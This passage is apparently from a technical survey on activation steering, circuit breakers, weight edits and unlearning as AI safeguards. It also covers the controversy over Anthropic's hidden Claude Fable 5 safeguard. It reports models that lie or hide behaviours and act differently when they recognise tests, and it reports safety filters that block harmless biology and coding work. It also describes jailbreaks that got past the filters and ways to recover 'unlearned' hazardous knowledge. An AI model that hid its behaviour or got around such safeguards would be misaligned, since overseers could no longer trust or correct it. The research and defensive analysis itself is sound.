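The researchers collected the projections of 912,000 answers and tried several limits. The 25th percentile worked best. It is roughly the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers, so some activations in those answers must fall below the limit, and capping affects them as well as conversations that have gone wrong. Capping a single layer had little effect. The best settings covered eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

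With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60%. Such jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the uncapped models, so roughly 26% to 35% would still succeed with capping. Lu and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. But they chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. None of the four benchmarks covers fiction or role play, where users often want the model to depart from its usual manner.

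The researchers also replayed several worrying conversations with capping on. In one, uncapped Llama had encouraged a user who wanted to leave the world behind. The capped model recognised serious distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people. These are individual examples, which the researchers used to confirm their choice of settings.

A limit set in one language may not suit another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the average activation of the ordinary Assistant fell below the limit set for English. Applying that limit would therefore alter normal answers in all of these languages, and most in those with little text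 on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether the answers would get worse.

### Steering towards honesty

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (April 2026), applied a similar idea to lying. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B fifty situations in which it had supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a colleague's code. One version of the instructions told the model to admit the mistake when asked, and the other told it to hide the mistake. The researchers then trained a linear probe to distinguish the activations for honest answers from those for dishonest ones. The probe's weights give a direction v of length one, and its offset gives a boundary m between honest and dishonest projections onto v.

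Their two methods leave a token alone if its projection ρ = h·v is at or above the boundary. Below it, they apply different corrections:

- steering to a target: h' = h + (s − ρ)v
- steering to a mirror image: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Suppose the boundary m is 2 and the target s is 6. The first method moves every token below the boundary to 6, whether it started at 1 or at 1.9. With α = 1, the second moves a token at 1 to 3 and a token at 1.9 to 2.1, so tokens just below the boundary change only slightly.

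The researchers used much greater strengths than those in this example. They set α to 4 for the mirror method and placed the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average for the other method. Those deviations describe averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, but the push is still strong.

The table compares both methods with a fixed vector on Llama. The first column gives a judge's honesty score out of 100 when the instructions told the model to lie. The MASK column refers to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere.

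| Method | Honesty when told to lie | Honest answers on MASK | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Steering to a target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Steering to a mirror image | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The model scored 93 when it was instructed to be honest and not steered, so none of the methods fully restored its normal honesty. Steering to a target also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by less than one. On Llama, the activations for many ordinary questions fell near or below the boundary, so the method kept correcting text that was not dishonest, much as CAST misclassified mathematics as harmful requests.

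Steering to a target on Llama cut dishonest answers on MASK by 60%, from 46.4% to 18.8%, compared with a 15% cut in earlier work at Anthropic. The mirror method cut them by 47%, and the target method cut them by about 41% on Qwen. The fixed vector cut them by 51% on Llama, so most of the improvement over the earlier work cannot come from the new formulas. Herbster and colleagues credit better training examples and a careful choice of layer.

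The methods worked much less well when steering was applied only to the reply and not to the prompt. On Llama, the honesty score for steering to a target fell from 77 to 42. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the malicious instruction as the model processes it, which would not help when the model lies without being instructed to.

Two other tests involve less direct pressure to lie. In a version of the game *Among Us*, two "impostors" have to deceive the other players to win. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute this to honesty because, they say, the methods don't measurably reduce the model's ability. But the target method did measurably reduce this model's ability, so some of the rise to 95% may reflect worse play by the impostors.

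In longer conversations, all three methods kept the model honest for five turns. The model repeated itself most with the fixed vector and least with the mirror method.

### Uncovering hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and are trained not to admit them when asked. An AI investigator questions each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When Herbster and colleagues steered the models towards honesty, the investigator succeeded in 83–91% of cases. It had succeeded in 42–44% without steering and in 35–39% with the original benchmark's honesty vector.

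Herbster and colleagues summarise this as a "confession rate" of 80% compared with 40%, but the figures count the investigator's correct guesses, which can come from other clues as well as confessions. They also cover only models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which are easier to expose. Sheshadri and colleagues reached 87% and 83% on the same kinds of model without using the activations. They had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Better honesty steering has therefore caught up with the best text-only method on these models, while the original honesty vector made the investigator less successful than having no tool.

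### Whether a trusted vector survives fine-tuning

A company could compute an honesty vector from a model it trusts and keep using it after training the model further. Herbster and colleagues tested this on a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on bad examples in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, then steered it with the honesty vector from the original model.

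| Model | Honest answers on MASK | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| After training on bad advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered to a target | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered to a mirror image | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The old vector still worked, and the models in AuditBench, which are also fine-tuned versions of Llama, are further examples. Zeng and colleagues' "evil" vector also carried over between a fine-tuned model and its original. But more honesty on MASK did not make the model safe, as at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. The gap between a model's self-reports and its behavior is a wider problem for steering.

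None of this fine-tuning trained the model against the vector itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when training rewards a model for a low score on a fixed probe, the score can fall while the bad behaviour continues. Ordinary training can have a similar result by accident. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them on a general dataset in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. On average, the removal lost 69% of its effect on behaviour, although training had restored almost none of the deleted direction. The models had learned to refuse by another route. Fine-tuning on a different dataset with reinforcement learning left the effect of the removal nearly intact. A model could in principle also learn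 another way to lie while its honesty direction stayed in place. A vector from a trusted model is therefore a good starting point after fine-tuning, but the developer has to test its effect again.

### Would a text filter miss the same behaviour?

Herbster and colleagues present steering as a complement to text filters, which they say cannot detect misalignment that arises independently of the user's input. This is true of input filters, but output filters check the reply regardless of its cause. The researchers did not test a filter, either alone or with steering.

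The studies suggest that a filter could work for flattery and drift. A language model scored sycophancy and counted harmful answers in the capping experiments by reading the text. A filter can do the same if an operator instructs it to look for these behaviours and gives it the whole conversation. Filters for weapons miss them because they look for something else. The argument for internal control is then convenience, since capping corrects the reply in a single pass. Honesty steering added no measurable delay when Llama served one user at a time.

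The case for steering over output filters is stronger for lying. The judge in the honesty tests had a note of what the model had done, but a filter in ordinary use would process only a fluent denial, with nothing in the text to contradict it. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models trained to recognise other models' lies barely did better on unfamiliar kinds of lie than models given only a written instruction. Steering does not require the operator to know the truth, provided that the model represents it and the vector points towards honesty.

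It is hard to confirm that a model represents the truth when it says something false. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many models trained to lie for research do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A false answer from such a model may be a mistake, which no honesty vector could correct. MASK reduces this problem by eliciting the model's beliefs separately, so its results are better evidence about lying than those of tests that only count false statements.

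## Circuit breakers and weight edits: constraints built into the weights

Honesty steering and activation capping work only while the serving software applies them, so anyone who runs the same weights in ordinary software gets the uncorrected model. Preventative steering avoids this because its effect stays in the weights after training. Developers have also trained or edited weights to block harmful answers.

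### Circuit breakers

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still produce a harmful answer if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that when they begin a harmful answer, their activations become useless for continuing it. Attackers can phrase a request in many ways, but Zou and colleagues expected the harmful answers to depend on similar activations. If so, the training should also work against attacks it did not include.

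The training data consists of a "circuit breaker set" of synthetic harmful text and a "retain set" of ordinary conversations, XSTest questions and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals. A model like Llama 3 would normally refuse the harmful requests, so its activations would be those of a refusal. The researchers therefore deleted the requests from the circuit breaker set and kept only the harmful replies.

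During training, they ran each text through a frozen copy of the original model and through a copy with small trainable additions (LoRA). They compared the two sets of activations with a different loss for each kind of text:

rerouting loss (harmful text) = ReLU(cos(h_original, h_trained))

retain loss (harmless text) = ‖h_original − h_trained‖

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the original activation on a harmful text is (3, 0, 4) and the trained model's is (4, 0, 3). The similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so the loss is high. If training moves the activation to (4, 0, −3), the similarity and the loss are both 0. ReLU keeps the loss at 0 when the similarity is negative, so the loss does not push the activation any further. The retain loss penalises any change to the activations on harmless text.

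At step t of T, the total loss is

loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Training therefore starts by disrupting harmful activations and ends by giving both losses equal weight. The researchers also tried pushing harmful activations towards a random direction, as the earlier method RMU did, but found that pushing them at right angles to their original direction gave a better balance between protection and ability.

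The table gives the average success rate over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. MT-Bench scores conversational answers out of 10, and the last column averages several tests of general ability.

| Model | Training | Attack success | MT-Bench | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Training against one kind of attack | 31.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
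| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3 |

Circuit breakers cut attack success by about 90% on both models and hardly changed the ability scores. The Mistral model trained against one kind of attack resisted that attack slightly better than Mistral with circuit breakers (the attack succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2%), but did much worse against most of the others. It also had a different training history, so that row is only a rough comparison. On Mistral with circuit breakers, attacks in which another language model rewrites the request still succeeded 23.3% of the time.

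Zou and colleagues chose their settings using a fixed set of attacks. Schwinn (2024) adapted attacks to the method in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and found the protection weaker than first reported, at least against an attacker with direct access to the model.

### Compared with steering at run time

Once a developer merges the LoRA additions into the weights, circuit breakers add no computation when the model is used, and the model runs in any ordinary serving software. But the merged constraint applies to everyone, and changing what it covers takes another round of training and testing. By contrast, an operator can change a steering vector's strength or switch it off between requests, for example to let a verified security researcher ask about malware.

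*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026, studies a method that isolates dual-use knowledge in separate modules, which an operator can turn on or off. As the title indicates, the modules have to be built during pretraining, when the model first learns from text, so the method can't help with a model that already exists.

The production safeguards that Anthropic and Google have described since 2024 rely on monitors that run alongside the model. The most relevant evidence from 2026 on constraints in the weights is about weight edits in general and *unlearning*, or training a model to forget a subject. Circuit breakers grew out of RMU, an unlearning method.

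### When a weight edit is a steering vector

Some weight edits do the same thing as steering, and simple algebra shows why. In each layer, the feed-forward network computes a list of internal numbers, a. An output matrix W turns them into a vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream h:

h' = h + Wa

The simplest change to W is a *rank-one* change, built from just two vectors, u and v:

ΔW = uvᵀ

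The entry in row i and column j of ΔW is uᵢ × vⱼ. With the edited matrix, the layer computes

h' = h + (W + uvᵀ)a = h + Wa + (v·a)u

The edit's whole effect is the last term, which pushes the residual stream along the fixed direction u with a strength v·a that depends linearly on the layer's current activations. GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model, which Wang and colleagues identified as steering, has this form.

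In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B without running a training loop. Qwen tended to repeat the same lines until it ran out of tokens, and did so on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked through Astra's method. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops. It took the difference between the mean activations and scaled it to length one, which gave u. It then changed columns of the output matrix in two layers:

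wⱼ' = wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

This is a rank-one change with vⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for each edited column and 0 for the others. If α is 1 and the edit covers every column, it removes the direction u from the layer's output. Astra's final edit used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest towards looping, so each of them pushed away from looping five times as strongly as it had pushed towards it. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

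A small example shows how the strength varies. Let u = (0, 1, 0), and let W have the columns (1, 2, 0) and (0, −1, 3). Editing only the first column with α = 2 turns it into (1, −2, 0), so v = (−4, 0). At a token where a = (3, 1), v·a is −12, so the edit adds −12u and changes the layer's output from (3, 5, 3) to (3, −7, 3). At a token where a = (0.5, 1), it adds only −2u.

The edit raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%, but much of this gain came from stopping the model from looping. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44–52% with its "thinking" mode off, which is the default, so the edit let Qwen use an ability it already had. On a small Gemma model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

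### The condition inside the edit

The vector v plays the part of the condition in conditional steering, because it determines which tokens get a strong push. Barry made this explicit by choosing v with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Barry labelled tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive and asked for the v that minimises Σ|vⱼ|, subject to

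- v·a ≤ −δ on looping tokens, so that each gets a push of at least δ away from looping
- |v·a| ≤ ε on productive tokens, so that they hardly change

No v met every constraint, so the program allowed violations but penalized them. With Astra's direction u, the resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests, and changed only an eighth as many weights. AlphaSteer's matrix works similarly for refusal. A weight edit can therefore be conditional without a test at run time, but, like any other classifier, its condition can fail on unfamiliar text.

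Other edits add almost the same vector to every token's activations. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained only those weights of the same Qwen model that mattered most for producing correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this raised its MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training concentrated the change on one channel in each of the first three layers, and the value of that channel barely varies from token to token. If v picks out only a channel whose value is always close to 5, for example, v·a is nearly constant, so the edit adds nearly the same vector each time. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which matched the accuracy of such an edit.

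The algebra also applies to part of what circuit breakers do. A LoRA addition is a sum of several rank-one changes. Where it alters an output matrix, it adds several directions to the residual stream, each with its own strength. Training can give this combination much more complicated effects than Astra's single direction, but it still adds to the model's computation and does not necessarily delete anything.

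### Unlearning that hides knowledge

If an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability, an edit meant to erase dangerous knowledge might only add an obstacle and leave the knowledge in place. Shone and Dunlap tested this on public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

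A Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the 23 models' results on WMDP-cyber, the usual test, a set of 1,987 questions on which the model picks A, B, C or D. Some of the models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. On questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first most of the time.

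A model might rank an answer first only because it sounds more plausible than the others, so this test alone is weak evidence that the model could help with an attack. Shone and Dunlap got stronger evidence by changing the models' internals. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, returning a few dozen to their state before unlearning put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. A few dozen neurons could hardly have stored all that knowledge, so the rest of the model must have kept much of it.

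They also found two ways that training had hidden the answers. In some models, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's later computation, much like a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In others, the right answer seems to emerge partway through the layers, and the model suppresses it near the output. Four methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) did this by greatly strengthening neurons that are active on all text. For TAR, these neurons' activations rose by up to several hundred times.

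Two further unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions mainly in one direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In effect, unlearning had steered these models away from the answer, and the standard formula for removing a direction largely reversed this. The low starting figures also suggest that comparing probabilities can miss hidden knowledge, since by that measure the models seemed to have forgotten most of the material.

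### What this means for using an edit as a safeguard

Hiding knowledge can still be useful when a company serves the model itself, because users can't change its neurons, but they may be able to recover the knowledge through prompts alone. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts tested models that had been made to forget information by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. Their summary, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten information that people can still recover. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) puts the highest recovery rate at 84.3% of tests.

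Hidden knowledge is a greater problem when a developer releases the weights. 新智元 recounts a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the models must still have held that knowledge.

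A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore evidence of how a model will answer under that test's conditions. To find out whether the knowledge is gone, a developer also has to reword the questions, compare the probabilities of the answers, and try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model or changing its activations. The same doubt applies to circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues describe them as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, but the rerouting loss requires only that activations point in a new direction, not that the model lose the underlying knowledge.

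Actually removing a fact would be harder to do precisely, because a model spreads each fact over many neurons. According to 新智元's account of Shone and Dunlap's companion study, deleting 15 of the 18 facts tested took between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. When the researchers intervened on the neurons a model used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead.

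## Claude Fable 5: safeguards hidden from users

Circuit breakers and unlearning change a model the same way for every user. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that, as a safeguard, it would weaken its newest public model on certain requests from a few customers without telling them. It listed steering vectors among the possible methods. Critics objected at once, and within 48 hours Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible.

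### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use, but has extra safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic did the same for attempts at distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers.

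A fourth safeguard covered work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors or light fine-tuning, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It described the safeguard in the 319-page system card, which covers the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, reproduces the original.

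Anthropic said it was worried that Claude would speed up other developers, who might then build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

The launch announcement listed only the three visible safeguards, so people learned of the fourth from the system card. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

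### Which method did Anthropic use?

The system card does not establish which of the three methods ran on customers' requests. The words "such as" also allow for a combination of them or a different method. Of the three, only steering necessarily works on activations.

The June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". This could mean steering, but serving software can also switch on small fine-tuned additions for a single request. Whatever the method, Anthropic needed a detector to choose the requests on which to weaken the model, and the original passage mentions "detection methods" without describing them. The case is therefore evidence that a leading developer was willing to steer a model on live requests, but not that it did so or that steering worked well.

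The revised card reports one finding about side effects. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic treated the model's apparent distress during these failures as a possible welfare problem and tracked it with probes and signs in the text. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but this doesn't show whether the model's answers on other subjects stayed as good. Anthropic wrote only that it expected little effect beyond the intended one. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on Phi-3 give a reason to measure this, because a refusal feature also ruined that model's performance on school mathematics.

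### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. It said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It added that hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false positives.

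The argument for hiding the safeguards is that an attacker learns less from each attempt. If users see a notice when the detector fires, an attacker can tell whether an attempt was detected, and some automated attacks use this information to improve the next one. To resist these attacks, a developer has to flag many harmless requests that are similar to harmful ones. When the only sign of detection is a slightly worse answer, the attacker has much less information to use.

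However, hiding a safeguard only slows probing. With a visible notice, one task would be enough to tell whether the safeguard is active, while without one it takes several. Suppose Fable 5 solves 90% of a certain kind of programming task normally and 50% when the safeguard limits it. Someone tries ten such tasks, all of which the detector treats alike, and concludes that the safeguard is active if fewer than eight succeed. That conclusion would be right at least 93% of the time, whether or not the safeguard was active.

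Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this extra work would matter. One argued that a state or large company would soon learn the pattern and treat a weakened answer as a refusal, so the policy would mostly deceive ordinary people. Another replied that an outsider who has never had the model's full help with AI research has nothing to compare a weakened answer with. The essay also questions why Anthropic chose visible fallbacks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where it had even more reason to use silent safeguards if silence makes them harder to defeat.

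### What users could not find out

A customer with a single problem can't run controlled tests. Suppose the safeguard limits 1% of a machine-learning engineer's requests, and Fable 5 fails on 10% of ordinary requests and 50% of limited ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 990 ordinary ones and 50 limited ones would fail. Only about one failure in 21 would involve the safeguard, but the engineer would have no way to tell which. They might spend days looking for a mistake in their own code or instructions. As mkotlikov pointed out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, they would also pay full price for the weakened answer.

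The engineer could not appeal either. The essay argues that user complaints helped Anthropic reduce false positives in its earlier classifiers. People can't report false positives they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose that information and much of the pressure to improve. The safeguard could also expand to more subjects without outsiders noticing.

A hidden safeguard can make many more users suspicious than it affects. The essay describes asking many friends in AI safety research whether their work might trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5, even though Anthropic had not named safety research as a target. The estimate that the safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic does not count people who stop trusting the model's other responses.

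The hidden safeguard would have given some customers a weaker model under the same name. It could be defended on the grounds that all training limits models in ways users can't see, but ordinary training gives everyone the same model.

Some of the criticism was about the policy itself and would apply to a visible safeguard too. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier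 and a fallback, as it did for the other subjects.

### The reversal

Anthropic then did what Lambert had suggested. It apologised, told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In the revised system card, all four new safeguards are classifiers. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

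Claude's apps fall back to another model automatically and show a notice naming the model that answered. The API, the interface for other software, by default blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can then have their software try another model, or they can choose to have Anthropic do this automatically.

| | Visible fallback | Hidden limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, weakened |
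| Can the user report a false positive? | Yes | Not knowingly |
| How an attacker learns that the detector fired | From one attempt | By comparing many answers |
| False positives, according to Anthropic | More | Very few |

Anthropic warned that users might now see more false positives. One reader of the essay was soon switched to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader found the answer so good that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. The mistaken flag did the reader little harm, and they could at least report it.

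A company can disclose or hide a safeguard regardless of how it works. It could tell users that it has steered an answer, or send a request to a weaker model without telling them. But steering is easier to hide, because the same model continues to answer in much the same style. A comparison of safeguards should therefore include what the user learns when one is triggered, as well as accuracy and cost.

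### False positives in the visible filters

One of Fable 5's visible safeguards is a cybersecurity filter that combines a probe with a text classifier, as Anthropic's earlier cascade did. This filter is the only confirmed use of internal control in Fable 5.

Anthropic set the filters to be cautious at launch. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, but fallbacks were much more common in some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming tasks, 20.9% of trials triggered a safeguard and finished on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The fallbacks seem to have removed most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, although differences of a few points could partly be chance.

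Soon afterwards, Anthropic came under pressure to make the cybersecurity filter stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide a way to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models returned on July 1 with a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

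The biology filter was even broader. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users complained about harmless requests triggering the filter, and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

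In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, mostly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

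The next version brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of the programming tool Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but the two are not the same, because part of the drop came from a change in the rules. The new rules allow Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them.

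The percentages also don't measure how often the filters originally flagged requests by mistake, or how many harmful requests the new versions miss. Anthropic reports that its retrained biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, and that tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards found no evidence of the most serious kind of jailbreak.

The problem persisted after these improvements. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

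### Steering in tests before release

Anthropic also steers its models to test them. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so good results can be misleading. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers suppress the activations that represent being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. The company reported such experiments for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and has continued them with later models.

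Mythos 5 showed more awareness of being tested than earlier models, both in training and in evaluations. Anthropic still thought this was unlikely to have undermined the main conclusions of its safety assessment, partly because of experiments that used steering or fine-tuning to make tests seem more realistic to the model. The researchers also steered Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded, which changed how it communicated during coding tasks.

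If a steered model behaves worse, it may no longer recognise the test, or the vector may have had a side effect on something else. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same strength can help distinguish these explanations. Unlike Fable 5's customers, the researchers know when they have steered the model and can compare its answers with and without the vector.

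## What makes steering unreliable, and what reliable use requires

Researchers need a steering vector to have much the same effect on every prompt, whether they are using it to test a model or to restrict it. Early steering studies mostly reported averages, which can improve even when many individual replies get worse.

### Effects that vary and reverse

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each question separately. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about opinions or personality traits that a model might express. For each set, they built a difference-in-means vector and added it to the activations of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait.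 They measured *steerability* as the slope of that preference against steering strength.

Suppose that on one question, the preference rises from −1 at the lowest strength to 2 at the highest, which gives a slope of 3/3 = 1. On another question, it falls from 1.5 to 0, which gives a slope of −0.5. The average slope is 0.25, so the vector appears to work weakly, even though it works well on the first question and shifts the preference in the wrong direction on the second.

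Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely between questions in every set, and that in several sets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. A follow-up, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tested vectors built from different kinds of prompt. Every kind moved the average in the intended direction, but each had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of test questions.

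The format of the questions explains part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the letters A and B to the two answers so that the vector would not just represent a letter. Even so, the models were often easier to steer when the wanted answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between sets of questions. Standard corrections for a model's preference for "A" don't solve this, because they adjust the model's initial preference and not how far steering moves it. Free-form replies have no answer letters, but other accidental features of a prompt could have a similar effect.

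Some behaviours were hard to steer in both models. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77, even though the models differ in size, design and training data. The follow-up found that steering works better when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions, so a developer can get some warning before steering anything. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to the same vector, (2, 0), as the differences (6, 0) and (−2, 0). But the second two differences point in opposite directions, so the average describes neither of them.

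Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Sets that were easy to steer without these instructions mostly remained easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But vectors tended to transfer better between prompts that already led to similar behaviour. This is a drawback for a safeguard, which has to work when a prompt has pushed the model far from its usual behaviour. Google's probes had a similar weakness on unfamiliar traffic.

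### When more of a direction does not mean more of a behaviour

In November 2026, Hewitt constructed counterexamples to two assumptions that developers often make about steering: that a stronger push produces more of the same behaviour, and that adding two vectors combines their effects. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had set out both ideas in 2024 as parts of the linear representation hypothesis. The first counterexample is the single vector that produces four different behaviours at four strengths. For the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task.

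This is possible because the layers after the intervention are not linear. Suppose a developer adds a vector at strength s, and two units in a later layer respond with a combined output of

ReLU(s − 2) − 3 × ReLU(s − 6)

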